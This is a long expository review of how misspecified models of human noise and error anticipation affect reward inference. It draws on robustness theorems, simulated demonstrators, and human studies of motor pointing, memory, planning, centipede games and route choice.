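The analysis uses two standards of equivalence between reward functions. The weaker requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. In both cases, the analysis assumes that the observer has unlimited data.

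Under the weaker standard, the noise-unaware model is robust to a wide range of demonstrators. The only requirements are that the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and that its most likely actions in each state are exactly those with the highest Q*. For example, a walker that expects no errors but acts randomly 10% of the time takes the ledge on 95% of trips. A softmax observer with β = 1 would estimate the ledge's advantage at 2.94 instead of 1, but would still identify the best route.

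A soft-optimal demonstrator can fail this condition because it may favour suboptimal actions. With the two-lane road, the soft-optimal walker takes the worse route 79% of the time. The noise-aware walker can also fail, as it does on the original ledge at β = 0.3, where it takes the better route only 49% of the time. A walker that foresees its own random actions can fail too. If it acts randomly 10% of the time and the drop carries a penalty of 100, it takes the road on 95% of trips. The noise-unaware model therefore still works when errors are distributed differently than it assumes, but not when the demonstrator changes plans because of them.

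Under the stronger standard, the noise-unaware model is robust only to noise-unaware demonstrators with a different β, and the soft-optimal model is robust only to soft-optimal demonstrators who weight entropy differently. Neither model is robust to the other kind of demonstrator, except where both models predict the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of what the soft-optimal model is robust to under the weaker standard. In the five-step ledge example, the observer picks the wrong route, so the model is not generally robust to noise-unaware demonstrators. Skalse and Abate consider the soft-optimal model less robust than the noise-unaware model but more robust than the assumption of perfect choice, which is not robust to any misspecification.

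### Small mistakes in the model

Under these definitions, two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so a slight error counts as much as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove differences due to potential shaping and to how rewards are divided among chance outcomes, then rescale both reward functions to the same size and compare them. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

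Skalse and Abate use this measure to give an exact condition for both models. The observer's error never exceeds a chosen limit if the demonstrator always behaves as the assumed model would under some reward function within that limit of the true one. To check a particular mismatch, a researcher can compute the reward function that would make the assumed model reproduce the behaviour, then measure its distance from the true one. For a soft-optimal demonstrator and a noise-unaware observer, the additions of −(1/β) × log p give that reward function.

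Their other results are pessimistic. They prove that if a model's predictions change continuously with the reward, no guarantee on the inferred reward holds against even arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy. The noise-unaware and soft-optimal models are both continuous in this sense. For example, a walker takes the ledge 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred ranking. A person who is nearly indifferent loses little if an observer gets the ranking wrong, but the distance measure doesn't reflect how much is at stake because it rescales every reward function to the same size.

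Errors about discounting or the environment can matter more than a wrong β, which never changes the inferred ranking if the rest of the model is correct. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, then for some reward functions the inferred reward is at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two rescaled reward functions, where 180° means complete opposition. Errors about outcome probabilities include being wrong about whether a slip from the ledge is a bad choice or an accident.

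These are worst cases over every possible reward function, so we can't tell from them how often a typical observer would make such a large error.

### Experiments with simulated demonstrators

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) measured how much assuming the wrong model of a demonstrator harms reward inference. They simulated demonstrators moving through random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. They trained a neural network to imitate an assumed kind of planner, then used it to infer the rewards from the demonstrations. They scored each inference by finding the optimal plan for the inferred rewards and calculating what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

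| Demonstrator | Observer assumes perfect choice | Observer assumes softmax over Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Makes perfect choices | 87% | 74% |
| Noise-unaware | 9% | 91% |

In this comparison, ignoring real noise did far more harm than assuming noise where there was none. Across 12 kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, assuming perfect choice earned 67% on average and assuming softmax over Q* earned 80%. When the network instead used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how the demonstrator planned, the average rose to 90%. But the network was an imperfect planner. For demonstrators who chose perfectly, it earned 87%, while a nearly exact calculation earned 98%.

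That calculation used the soft-optimal value formula and earned only 9% when the demonstrator was noise-unaware. The low score is more likely to reflect a mismatch in the amount of noise than in what the demonstrator expects, so it should not be read as a direct measurement of the confusion between the two models. Shah and colleagues used the formula as a smooth substitute for perfect planning, and the result is almost the same as for an observer who assumes perfect choice.

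Chan and colleagues used exact Bayesian inference instead of a neural network, on small random tasks with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism about chance events and an exaggerated sense of control. Their default observer assumed a noise-aware demonstrator with β = 10. When the simulated person had one of the other biases, this observer could end up with a worse estimate than its prior.

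In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to be part of their plan. The default observer, who assumes noisy rationality, concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as large. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than the default one. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and steep discounting, did less harm than assuming noisy rationality.

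Chan and colleagues also found that errors can help an observer who models them correctly. A perfect walker always takes the ledge, whether the road costs 4 or 40, but a noisy walker takes it more often when the road is worse. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, the observer learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver behaved much the same under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved in two distinct ways across the four, which roughly halved the number of plausible candidates.

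Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, come closer to the present question because their observer assumes soft-optimality. They first prove that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, for any set of demonstrations there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny regions around the observed actions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to err in this way.

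Hong and colleagues' second, more encouraging theorem limits the average squared error in the inferred reward to a constant times the relative entropy between the demonstrator's true choice probabilities and those of the assumed model. The theorem requires both models to be strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. This condition can fail even in simple tasks. They describe a small grid where going up is the best move if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

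In the ledge example, with a one-lane road and a drop penalty of 4, the soft-optimal walker takes the ledge 81% of the time, and the noise-unaware model predicts 73%. The relative entropy at the fork is only 0.02, and the observer overestimates the ledge's advantage by 0.44. With two lanes, the relative entropy is 0.59 and the estimate is wrong by 2.33. A small error in predicted behaviour goes with a small error in reward in this example, but a mistake about what the walker expects can make both errors large.

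Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of a demonstrator affect the inferred reward. In their simulated grids, an agent could walk to a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer, smaller reward, and moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the error in the model but stayed limited. The demonstrators who underestimated the risk resemble noise-unaware ones in expecting to stick to their plans more reliably than they will, although they misjudge the randomness of the environment rather than that of their own choices.

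The paper also includes human data from Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played, and they often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then inferred the pad's position using models of the demonstrator that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred position was.

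Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise this work for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined, and for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. By that measure, two reward functions with opposite rankings can be very close if both are small. These are fair objections to the theorem, but the two papers also study different problems. Hong and colleagues' experiments have only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. They note that restricting the possible reward functions may remove some of their worst cases, provided the true one is still allowed. An observer who already knows most of what a person wants is probably much safer than one who starts from nothing.

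None of the three studies isolates the effect of confusing demonstrators who anticipate their own noise with those who don't. Their designs could be adapted to do so, for example by generating behaviour with one value formula and inferring rewards with another at the same β.

### When the mistake does no harm

The choice of model doesn't matter if the demonstrator makes only one choice, because there are no later errors to anticipate, or if later choices are almost certain on every route. For example, with a one-lane road and a penalty of 100 for falling, all three walkers take the ledge 73% of the time, and an observer who mistakes one for another still infers the correct difference of 1. More generally, a noise-unaware observer of a soft-optimal walker infers the correct difference whenever the amounts wrongly added to each route are equal.

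Assuming the wrong model is less risky when the demonstrator is more reliable. With the two-lane road and a penalty of 4 for the drop, the noise-unaware observer ranks the routes wrongly only if the soft-optimal walker's β is below about 2.7. At β = 10, the observer estimates the ledge's advantage as 0.72, which is too low but has the right sign.

The error can also be harmless if the observer only wants to imitate the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate note that the inferred reward then need not match the demonstrator's real preferences, as long as it helps with the imitation. The observer who thinks the ledge is 1.33 worse than the road still correctly predicts that the walker will take the ledge 21% of the time.

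This works only while the task stays the same. If one lane of the road closed, the soft-optimal walker would take the ledge 81% of the time, but the noise-unaware observer would still predict 21%, because losing one of two equally good lanes doesn't change the "max". Chan and colleagues similarly note that a robot may have to act in new surroundings or move differently from the person it learned from. In those cases, copying the person's actions may be useless, and the robot needs to know the reward.

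## Whether people allow for their own imprecision when they move

Simulated demonstrators plan however a researcher programs them to, so they can't show which model fits people. Fast pointing is a good source of evidence because people know that when they hurry, their finger lands a few millimetres from where they aimed, and an experimenter can measure this scatter and penalize misses.

### Pointing beside a penalty circle

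In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to reach quickly for a green circle on a touch screen. A red circle of the same size partly overlapped it. Touching green earned 100 points, and touching red lost 100 or 500, depending on the condition. A touch in the overlap counted for both, and a touch outside both circles scored nothing. According to *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013), each circle had a radius of about 9 mm, and the centres were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart. Each person's touches formed a round, bell-shaped cloud around the point they aimed at.

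Suppose a person's touches have a standard deviation of 4.05 mm in each direction, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues, and the circles are at their closest. The person can move their aim point from the centre of the green circle directly away from the red one.

| Shift away from red | Touches green | Touches red | Average points, penalty 100 | Average points, penalty 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
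| 0 mm | 91% | 41% | 51 | −112 |
| 4 mm | 81% | 12% | 69 | 21 |
| 7 mm | 59% | 3% | 56 | 44 |
| 10 mm | 32% | 0.4% | 31 | 30 |

The best shift is just under 4 mm for the smaller penalty and just under 7 mm for the larger one. A person who expected to land exactly where they aimed would ignore the size of the penalty, because every green point outside the red circle would look equally good. The real participants shifted their aim as the payoffs changed. They earned between 92.0% and 106.9% of what the best aim points would bring on average. (A lucky run can beat an average, so the figure can exceed 100%.)

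People also adapt when their scatter changes. Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Compensation for Changes in Task-Relevant Movement Variability*, artificially increased participants' scatter, and participants adjusted their aim to compensate. A lifelong habit can't fully explain this, because they had no practice with the altered scatter before the experiment. Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney (2012), in *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, had people reach around an invisible obstacle that cost them money to touch. Their movements agreed well with those of an ideal planner with the same noise.

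However, high earnings are weaker evidence than they seem that people know their own scatter accurately. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who believes that their touches spread evenly over a disc, and found that this person would aim less than 1 mm from the best point on average and earn 97.0% of the maximum in the 2003 task. Someone who thought the variance of their touches was a quarter of its true value would earn 96%, though someone who overestimated it fourfold would earn only 74%. *Dissecting Bayes* (2024) makes the general point that simple rules of thumb can earn arbitrarily close to what an ideal planner would. The 2003 results therefore show that people don't ignore their scatter completely, since they would then lose heavily when the circles are close and the penalty is 500, but people could still be badly wrong about its size and shape.

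### Harder layouts and a virtual cliff

With one penalty circle, the best aim point always lies on the line through the two centres, so a person only has to decide how far along it to aim. Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues (2004), in *Planning Rapid Movements to Maximize Gain in Scenes with Multiple Regions*, removed this simplification by adding a second penalty circle. Hitting the target earned 40 points, hitting one penalty circle lost 50, and hitting the other lost 10 or 20. Six people took part after 300 practice reaches without penalties. Their aim points were slightly off the optimum, but five of the six had earnings statistically indistinguishable from the optimal earnings. Their aim also showed no trend over the session. This suggests that they worked out roughly where to aim at the start, unlike a Sarsa learner, which has to learn a safe path by falling.

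Wu and co-authors published a harder version of the task in 2006, in which the best aim point lay inside one of the penalty circles, and participants did not find it. According to *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (2016), the same people aimed optimally when the layout was symmetric and the best point lay inside the target. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that good performance in the easier task may come from simple, intuitive strategies. Someone who aims away from the red circle, and further away when the penalty is larger, will do well in the 2003 task and badly in the 2006 one without calculating an expected gain.

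In *Does risk-sensitivity transfer across movements?*, O'Brien and Ahmed (2013) had healthy young adults move a cursor as close as they could to the edge of a virtual cliff without going over, either by reaching with an arm or by leaning with their whole body. Participants scored more points the closer they stopped to the edge. O'Brien and Ahmed varied the penalty for going over and sometimes added random noise to the cursor. They compared each person's stopping points with those of a model that had the same scatter and maximised average points. People went closer to the edge than the model in both kinds of movement, and the difference was larger when they leaned.

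A person who underestimates their scatter would aim too close to the edge of the area that earns points. Suppose a reach earns one point per centimetre up to an edge 30 cm away and nothing beyond it, and the person's reaches have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The best aim is 2.2 cm short of the edge, which the person then overshoots about once in 80 reaches. If they believe the standard deviation is 0.5 cm, they aim 1.3 cm short, overshoot once in ten reaches and still earn 93% of the best possible average score. If they expect no scatter, they aim at the edge, overshoot half the time and earn 53%.

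But a person who knows their scatter and likes taking risks would also stop too close. *Does risk-sensitivity transfer across movements?* calls its participants risk-seeking, but this describes where they stopped and fits either explanation. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* (2019), participants made quick out-and-back reaches on a tablet for points, and the experimenters then showed them how their movements scattered. Their aim did not improve. If ignorance of the scatter were the whole problem, this information should have helped, so the participants probably either liked the risk or didn't know how to use the information to aim better.

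Practice doesn't reliably correct this either. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, 10 of 15 participants were still aiming sub-optimally after 45 blocks of trials over nine days. People have the same difficulty with the timing of a movement, such as when a ski jumper tries to take off as near the end of the ramp as possible. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* (2015) found that people timed their actions poorly when being slightly late was penalized far more than being slightly early, or the reverse.

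These results don't exactly match any of the three demonstrators. The participants stopped short of the edge, which someone who expected no errors would have no reason to do, but most left a smaller margin than their scatter called for. An observer who assumes people predict their own errors perfectly would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that these participants liked danger or didn't much mind falling.

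### What people believe about their scatter

Zhang and colleagues tested people's beliefs about their own errors more directly. Eighteen people first made 300 practice reaches to a circle 1.4 cm wide, each within 400 milliseconds, and saw where every valid touch landed. Then, without reaching, they made 1,000 choices about which of two targets, a circle or a rectangle, would be easier to hit. They knew that they would later try to hit eight of the targets they had picked, for $1 each.

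Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, with a typical ratio of 1.44 to 1, so a tall rectangle was easier to hit than a wide one of the same size. Hardly anyone took this into account. Eight of the 18 people picked the target with the larger area, as though their touches were equally likely to land anywhere. The other ten had a fairly good idea of how widely their touches scattered, but eight of them treated the scatter as equally wide in every direction.

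Choosing by area is a different mistake from expecting no errors, because someone who never expected to miss would think every target equally easy. The people who chose by area knew they could miss, but didn't account for how their misses clustered around the point they aimed at. Neither the noise-aware nor the noise-unaware model describes them well.

A second experiment doubled the practice to 600 reaches, but two of the 12 new participants still chose by area. When everyone then had to reach for each target right after choosing it, nobody chose by area. However, six of the 12 now underestimated their scatter, and most of those who had treated it as rounder than it was still did. People in the 2003 experiment also saw the result of every reach, which may be why they did so well.

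People also misjudge the shape of their own error distribution when they aim. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (2010), experimenters altered what participants saw so that their errors were larger in one direction. They shifted their aim away from the penalty region by similar amounts whether it was beside, above or below the target.

More recent work suggests why seeing the result matters so much. In *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation*, 16 people made fast reaches and then indicated the direction they thought their hand had gone. Their reaches had an average standard deviation of about 3°, while their sense of where the hand had ended up had one of about 5°. In *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence*, which used the same test with 20 people, the figures were 4° and 7°. Because people sense their hand's position less precisely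 than they reach, someone who relies on feeling alone will find it hard to learn how much their reaches vary.

People can also learn a safety margin from experience, without explicitly forecasting their errors. In *Learning from the value of your mistakes* (2013), participants learned to reach while a force pushed their arm off course. When the experimenters added a cliff-like region on one side, participants corrected less than before for errors of the same size that took them away from it. This left them on the safe side of their target, much as Sarsa learns to keep away from the cliff.

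### Execution noise and choice noise

All of these errors are execution noise, in which a person's body does something other than the action they chose, as when a walker's foot slips on the ledge. In choice noise, the person chooses an action worse than the best one available, as when a walker decides to step off for no good reason.

When a person points, the action is choosing an aim point and the outcome is where the finger lands. The scatter is therefore randomness in outcomes, like the scatter of the golfer's shots. A single reach involves no later choice to anticipate, so the noise-unaware, noise-aware and soft-optimal models all give an aim point the same value. All three predict that people will aim away from the red circle, and further away when the penalty for hitting it is larger. The pointing experiments support including scatter in any model of a person's surroundings, but they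 don't favour any of the three models over the others.

A softmax choice among landing points would spread touches evenly over the part of the green circle outside the overlap, because all the points there are worth the same. Raising the penalty would thin out the touches in the red circle and leave the rest much as they were. Real touches instead form a bell-shaped cloud that moves with the aim point, so a person can avoid the red circle only by landing in the green circle less often. If a researcher insists on treating each miss as the person's own error, the closest match among the models computed earlier is a walker who foresees stake-independent noise. That walker also keeps further away when the drop gets deeper, which the noise-aware walker often does not.

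Treating the scatter as choice noise would also distort the inferred reward. A person with a standard deviation of 4 mm who aims 7 mm from the centre of the green circle does so to protect their score. An observer who assumed that the finger always landed where the person wanted would conclude that the person preferred the far side of the circle to the middle.

Movement errors depend partly on the stakes, however, and more so outside the laboratory than they seem to inside it. People can usually reduce their scatter by slowing down, and Zhang and colleagues imposed a time limit partly to prevent this. In *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) let people choose their speed while the value of the target fell steadily to zero. The performance of 13 of their 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal. A walker near a real cliff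 would presumably slow down too, and so slip less often where a slip matters most. Danger may also have a direct effect. In *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making*, O'Brien and Ahmed (2015) had people perform on a raised platform, and greater physical arousal went with less variable movement.

The boundary between the two kinds of noise also depends on how much time people have to think. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, model pointing as a shift from a prior strategy to a better one, limited by how much information the person can process. Their model is close to the default-policy variant. They varied the time allowed before moving as a proxy for the amount of computation. To the extent that touches become less accurate when people have less time to plan, some of the apparent motor noise comes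 from decisions people haven't finished making.

### Two targets and one time limit

Most of these experiments involve one reach at a time, so they can't show whether people plan for errors they will make later. *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements* (2009) comes closer to testing this. Five people tried to hit two targets in a row within a fixed time, so more time on one left less for the other, and rushed movements are less accurate. When planning the first movement, they therefore had to consider how imprecise the second would be. When one target was worth more, an ideal planner would have given it more time, but the participants did not.

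That looks like a failure to plan for later imprecision, but the results in *Planning multiple movements within a fixed time limit* (Zhang, Wu and Maloney, 2010) make this less certain. Even after extensive training, participants still ignored the payoffs when dividing up the time, yet they earned as much as the ideal planner or more. The experimenters had calculated the ideal from people's accuracy under externally imposed time limits, and people turned out to be less accurate under those limits than when they chose the same timing themselves. The imposed limits reduced expected earnings by about 17%. The participants may have planned poorly and made up for it by moving better than the calculation assumed, so we can't tell from these experiments how well people forecast their later scatter.

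Even if people could predict the scatter of their later movements well, that would not show that they foresee lapses of judgement. Someone who practises pointing can see hundreds of misses and measure how far each fell from the target they were aiming at. A bad decision is harder to recognise, because it usually seemed right when the person made it and the outcome may be partly due to luck. To foresee one, a person must also expect to choose later an action they now consider a mistake. In their review *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory*, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2008) compare movement tasks with economic ones that have the same mathematical structure. They conclude that people come close to the optimum when they move, but often misjudge probabilities when they choose between gambles. How well someone allows for their imprecise movements may therefore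 be a poor guide to how well they allow for their poor decisions.

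## Whether people foresee their own errors in multi-step decisions

In *Forgetting We Forget* (2011), the economist Keith Ericson let people choose between a smaller payment that would arrive automatically and a larger one that they would have to remember to claim months later. How much larger the second payment had to be before people chose it showed how likely they thought they were to remember. Their choices implied that they expected at least a 75% chance of remembering, but they claimed the payment only about half the time.

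A noise-unaware person would have put the probability of remembering to claim the payment at 100%, and a person with a correct forecast would have put it at about 50%. These participants' forecasts were at least halfway from the correct one to 100%. Suppose one of them turns down an automatic $14 for the chance to claim $20. If they expect to remember 75% of the time, that chance is worth $15 to them and the choice makes sense. An observer who assumed that their forecast was correct would value the chance at $10 and conclude that they enjoy gambling.

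People sometimes know that their memory will fail but don't use this knowledge. Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) had people study word pairs and predict how many they would recall later. The predictions were about the same whether the test was ten minutes, a week or a year away. When each person made predictions for several delays, the predictions closely matched actual recall. People also took the delay into account when asked how much they would forget instead of how much they would remember. A person may therefore plan like a noise-aware demonstrator only when something reminds them of their lapses.

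People can also expect too many errors. *A Stability Bias in Human Memory* (Kornell and Bjork, 2009) reports 12 experiments in which participants were told that they could study a list of word pairs between one and four times before a test. They predicted little or no benefit from the extra study, although they learned a great deal from it. Someone new to a task might similarly plan around mistakes that practice will soon remove.

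A person who forgets to claim a payment never considers the choice, whereas the softmax rule describes people who consider their options and sometimes pick a worse one. There is less evidence on whether people foresee this second kind of error.

### Planning around a later choice

Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), in *Do People Plan?*, tested the more basic question of whether people take their later choices into account at all. Participants saw a decision tree on a screen and chose Up or Down. A random event then moved them to one of two positions with equal probability. They chose again, and a second random event determined their payoff, between £0 and £20. The average payoffs in one of the trees were as follows:

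| First choice | If the second choice is random | If the second choice is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Up | £11.88 | £12.50 |
| Down | £9.25 | £15.00 |

Down leads to some very bad payoffs, but a participant can avoid them with an obvious second choice. Bone and colleagues designed every tree so that anyone who prefers better odds of more money should make the same first choice, whatever their attitude to risk. The correct first choice was always worth at least £2.50 more on average.

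Fifty-five people each played four decision trees. They made the correct choice 97% of the time at the second step but only 34% of the time at the first, which is worse than tossing a coin. Twenty-three people never got the first choice right, and seven got it right every time. Bone and colleagues estimate that about 72% of participants intended to make the wrong first choice and that everyone departed from their intention 13% of the time.

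None of the three demonstrators behaves like this. In the tree above, a noise-unaware demonstrator who cares only about average money never chooses Up more than half the time, however low its β. The noise-aware demonstrator chooses Up at most 51% of the time, and the soft-optimal one at most 53%. Both reach these rates only at a very low β, where they would make far more than 3% of their second choices badly.

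The participants chose as if their later decisions would be random, though those decisions were nearly perfect. The runner makes the same mistake by avoiding the ridge trail because of a wrong turn they would never take. The participants may have made this mistake without having a low opinion of their own judgement because, as Bone and colleagues note, a person who ignores the second choice and compares all the payoffs on each side is implicitly treating that choice as random.

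Making people think about the second step hardly helped. In another version, 45 people had to commit to their second choices when they made their first, and 33% of their first choices were correct. They improved a little with practice, from 29% on the first attempt to 40% on the fourth, while the original group didn't improve. Bone and colleagues suggest that committing made people think about the side of the tree they had picked, but not about what they would have done on the other side.

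The experiment provides little evidence on whether people foresee their own errors, because participants made so few errors at the second step that a correct forecast would be almost the same as a forecast of perfect choice. It does show that an observer can go wrong by assuming that participants forecast their later choices at all. An observer who saw these first choices and assumed competent planning would infer that most participants preferred less money.

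### Other people's errors in the centipede game

Bone and colleagues also ran the experiment with 26 pairs. One person made the first choice, the other made the second, and both received the same payoff. The first players were correct 31% of the time, so they took little account of their partner's later choice, just as participants who made both choices had neglected their own. Research on games has more often found that people respond to what others will do, including others' mistakes.

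In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take the larger of two amounts of money, which ends the game. In the four-move version, the first player can start by taking 40 cents and leaving 10 for the other. Each pass doubles both amounts and lets the other player take the larger one. If both players always pass, the first gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60.

On the last move, the second player gains by taking $3.20 instead of passing. A first player who foresees this should take the money on the third move, and by the same reasoning should take the 40 cents on the first move. Real players rarely do this. Passing makes more sense if the other player might make a mistake later and leave a player who passes with a larger amount.

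*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) defines agent quantal response equilibrium, a model that treats each player at each move as a separate agent. In the standard version, each agent chooses by softmax and correctly forecasts the choice probabilities of every later agent, including the same player's later selves. In a one-player game, this model is the noise-aware demonstrator.

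The table compares predictions for the four-move game with the results of 281 games. The observed rates and the predictions in the next column are from *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015). The last two columns apply softmax with the same β, 1.70 per dollar, but change which errors players are assumed to foresee.

| Move | Observed rate of taking | Players foresee all errors | Players foresee only the other's errors | Players foresee no errors |
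|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 25% | 21% | 58% |
| Second | 38% | 32% | 30% | 66% |
| Third | 64% | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Fourth | 75% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Players who foresaw no errors would take much too early. Even with a new β chosen to fit the data, a model that assumes such players fits hardly better than one that assumes a coin toss at every move. But it makes little difference whether players foresee their own errors as well as the other player's, because each player has at most one later move and would lose little by getting it wrong compared with what they could gain from the other player's mistake.

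The version in which players ignore their own future errors fits slightly better, but this is weak evidence for it. Its advantage comes entirely from the first move, where both versions predict far too much taking and it predicts a little less. McKelvey and Palfrey improved the fit much more by adding generous players who always pass, whose share they estimated at 4%. So foreseen errors can explain some of the passing that earlier researchers attributed to altruism, but probably not all of it.

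The model fits the six-move game less well. It predicts that 24% of first players will take immediately, but only 2 of 281 did. The best-fitting β is also about a third of what it was in the four-move game, though the payoffs follow the same pattern. β may therefore reflect something other than noise, such as generosity or a hope that the other player is generous.

McKelvey and Palfrey report that in agent quantal response equilibrium, predicted behaviour can change when the same game is divided into moves differently, even though standard theory treats the two versions as equivalent. They found that this matched some earlier experiments. The noise-aware and noise-unaware models share this property, but a soft-optimal demonstrator planning alone, without chance events, does not, because the probability of each complete path depends only on its total reward. The comparison is indirect, since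 the experiments involved more than one player.

Later work has also focused on what players believe about each other. *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Rampal and Stragliotto, 2023) extends the model to players who differ in skill and are uncertain how skilled their opponents are. A player can be realistic about an opponent's skill and still be overconfident about their own.

### Routes through a road network

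The soft-optimal model has been best developed for human behavior in transport research. *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) introduced the recursive logit model, in which a driver chooses one road link at a time. Each link has a negative utility, and the value of reaching a junction follows the soft Bellman equation. This is equivalent to a single softmax choice among all possible routes, including infinitely many with loops, so researchers don't need to list the routes a driver might have considered.

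Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists attribute such randomness to facts hidden from the researcher, as Rust did in his study of bus engine replacement. For example, a driver who takes a longer road may have an errand there. The recursive logit can therefore fit a set of trips well even if the drivers made no errors to foresee.

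Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, fitted the recursive logit model to 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network of 7,459 links. The estimates were sensible, with drivers avoiding long travel times, left turns and, above all, U-turns. But the model has a problem with overlapping routes. Suppose a driver can turn left onto one route or right onto a road that splits into two routes just before the destination. If all three routes are equally good, the recursive logit gives each a probability of one third, so the driver turns right two thirds of the time. Mai and colleagues write that one would instead expect an even split between left and right.

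Ziebart and colleagues, by contrast, saw the equal thirds as an advantage in their three-path example. The noise-unaware and noise-aware models both give the even split that Mai and colleagues expect. Only the soft-optimal driver favors the right because of the later fork, just as it favors duplicated actions.

Mai and colleagues tested two corrections. The link size correction adjusts the utility of links that many overlapping routes are likely to share, and the other lets the amount of randomness vary across the network. For each of 40 random divisions of the data, they estimated each version on 80% of the trips and predicted the other 20%.

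| Model | Average prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain recursive logit | 3.39 |
| Varying randomness | 3.34 |
| Link size | 3.25 |
| Both corrections | 3.20 |

The error is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the route taken. Both corrections together raise the typical probability of that route by about a fifth. Mai and colleagues also estimate less randomness at junctions with more outgoing links, which shrinks the entropy bonus where it would otherwise be largest.

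Real drivers therefore don't seem to value extra routes as much as the plain soft-optimal model implies. The model treats hidden tastes as independent, so it ignores the fact that someone who dislikes a stretch of road will dislike every route that uses it. Because this could explain the difference, it doesn't mean that drivers expect to drive perfectly.

The correction also changes the model's estimate of drivers' preferences. In the plain model, the penalty for each additional link is 0.165 times the penalty for a unit of travel time. Including link size lowers this ratio to 0.115, a fall of 30%. A robot taxi that used the first estimate would take longer detours to avoid junctions than one that used the second.

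### Putting two models on the same data

The Pittsburgh taxi study comes closest to directly comparing the noise-unaware and soft-optimal models on human behaviour. Its trajectory rule, which amounts to the soft-optimal model on a road network, predicted routes slightly better than the noise-unaware model, softmax over Q*. But the soft-optimal model had trouble with overlapping routes in Borlänge, where nobody seems to have tried softmax over Q*.

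No study from 2020 to 2026 appears to have fitted both models to the same multi-step human decisions. Researchers tend to choose one value formula and use it throughout. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making in old age* computes optimal values for people who look one, two or three steps ahead and adds noise only when they act. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* likewise adds noise to optimal planning. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* uses the noise-aware formula, calculating each action's value assuming that the player's later choices will follow the same softmax rule. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) uses soft Bellman equations to model how people divide their planning effort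 among future situations.

These choices could affect the conclusions. The study of ageing found that older adults both plan fewer steps ahead and respond more noisily. If a reward requires two further correct moves, and a person expects to get each one right 80% of the time, the reward is worth only 64% of its full value to them. A researcher whose model leaves out this expectation might conclude that the person hadn't looked far enough ahead to see the reward. Older adults may really plan less deeply, but fitting a model that includes anticipated errors to the same data would help rule out the possibility that they only expect to make more mistakes.

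*Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that people plan less when their environment becomes more random. If people treat their own errors the same way, those who know they are unreliable might stop looking ahead instead of working out the consequences of their errors.

### Lapses of attention

The softmax rule makes serious errors rare, but a person who has stopped paying attention may not notice how serious an error is. Psychologists often account for both kinds of error by assuming that a person chooses at random with some fixed probability and otherwise follows softmax. *A generalized method for dynamic noise inference in modeling sequential decision-making* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) models a person or animal as switching between an attentive state and a random one, so that lapses can come in runs. Researchers can then infer from the pattern of choices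 which state is more likely on each trial.

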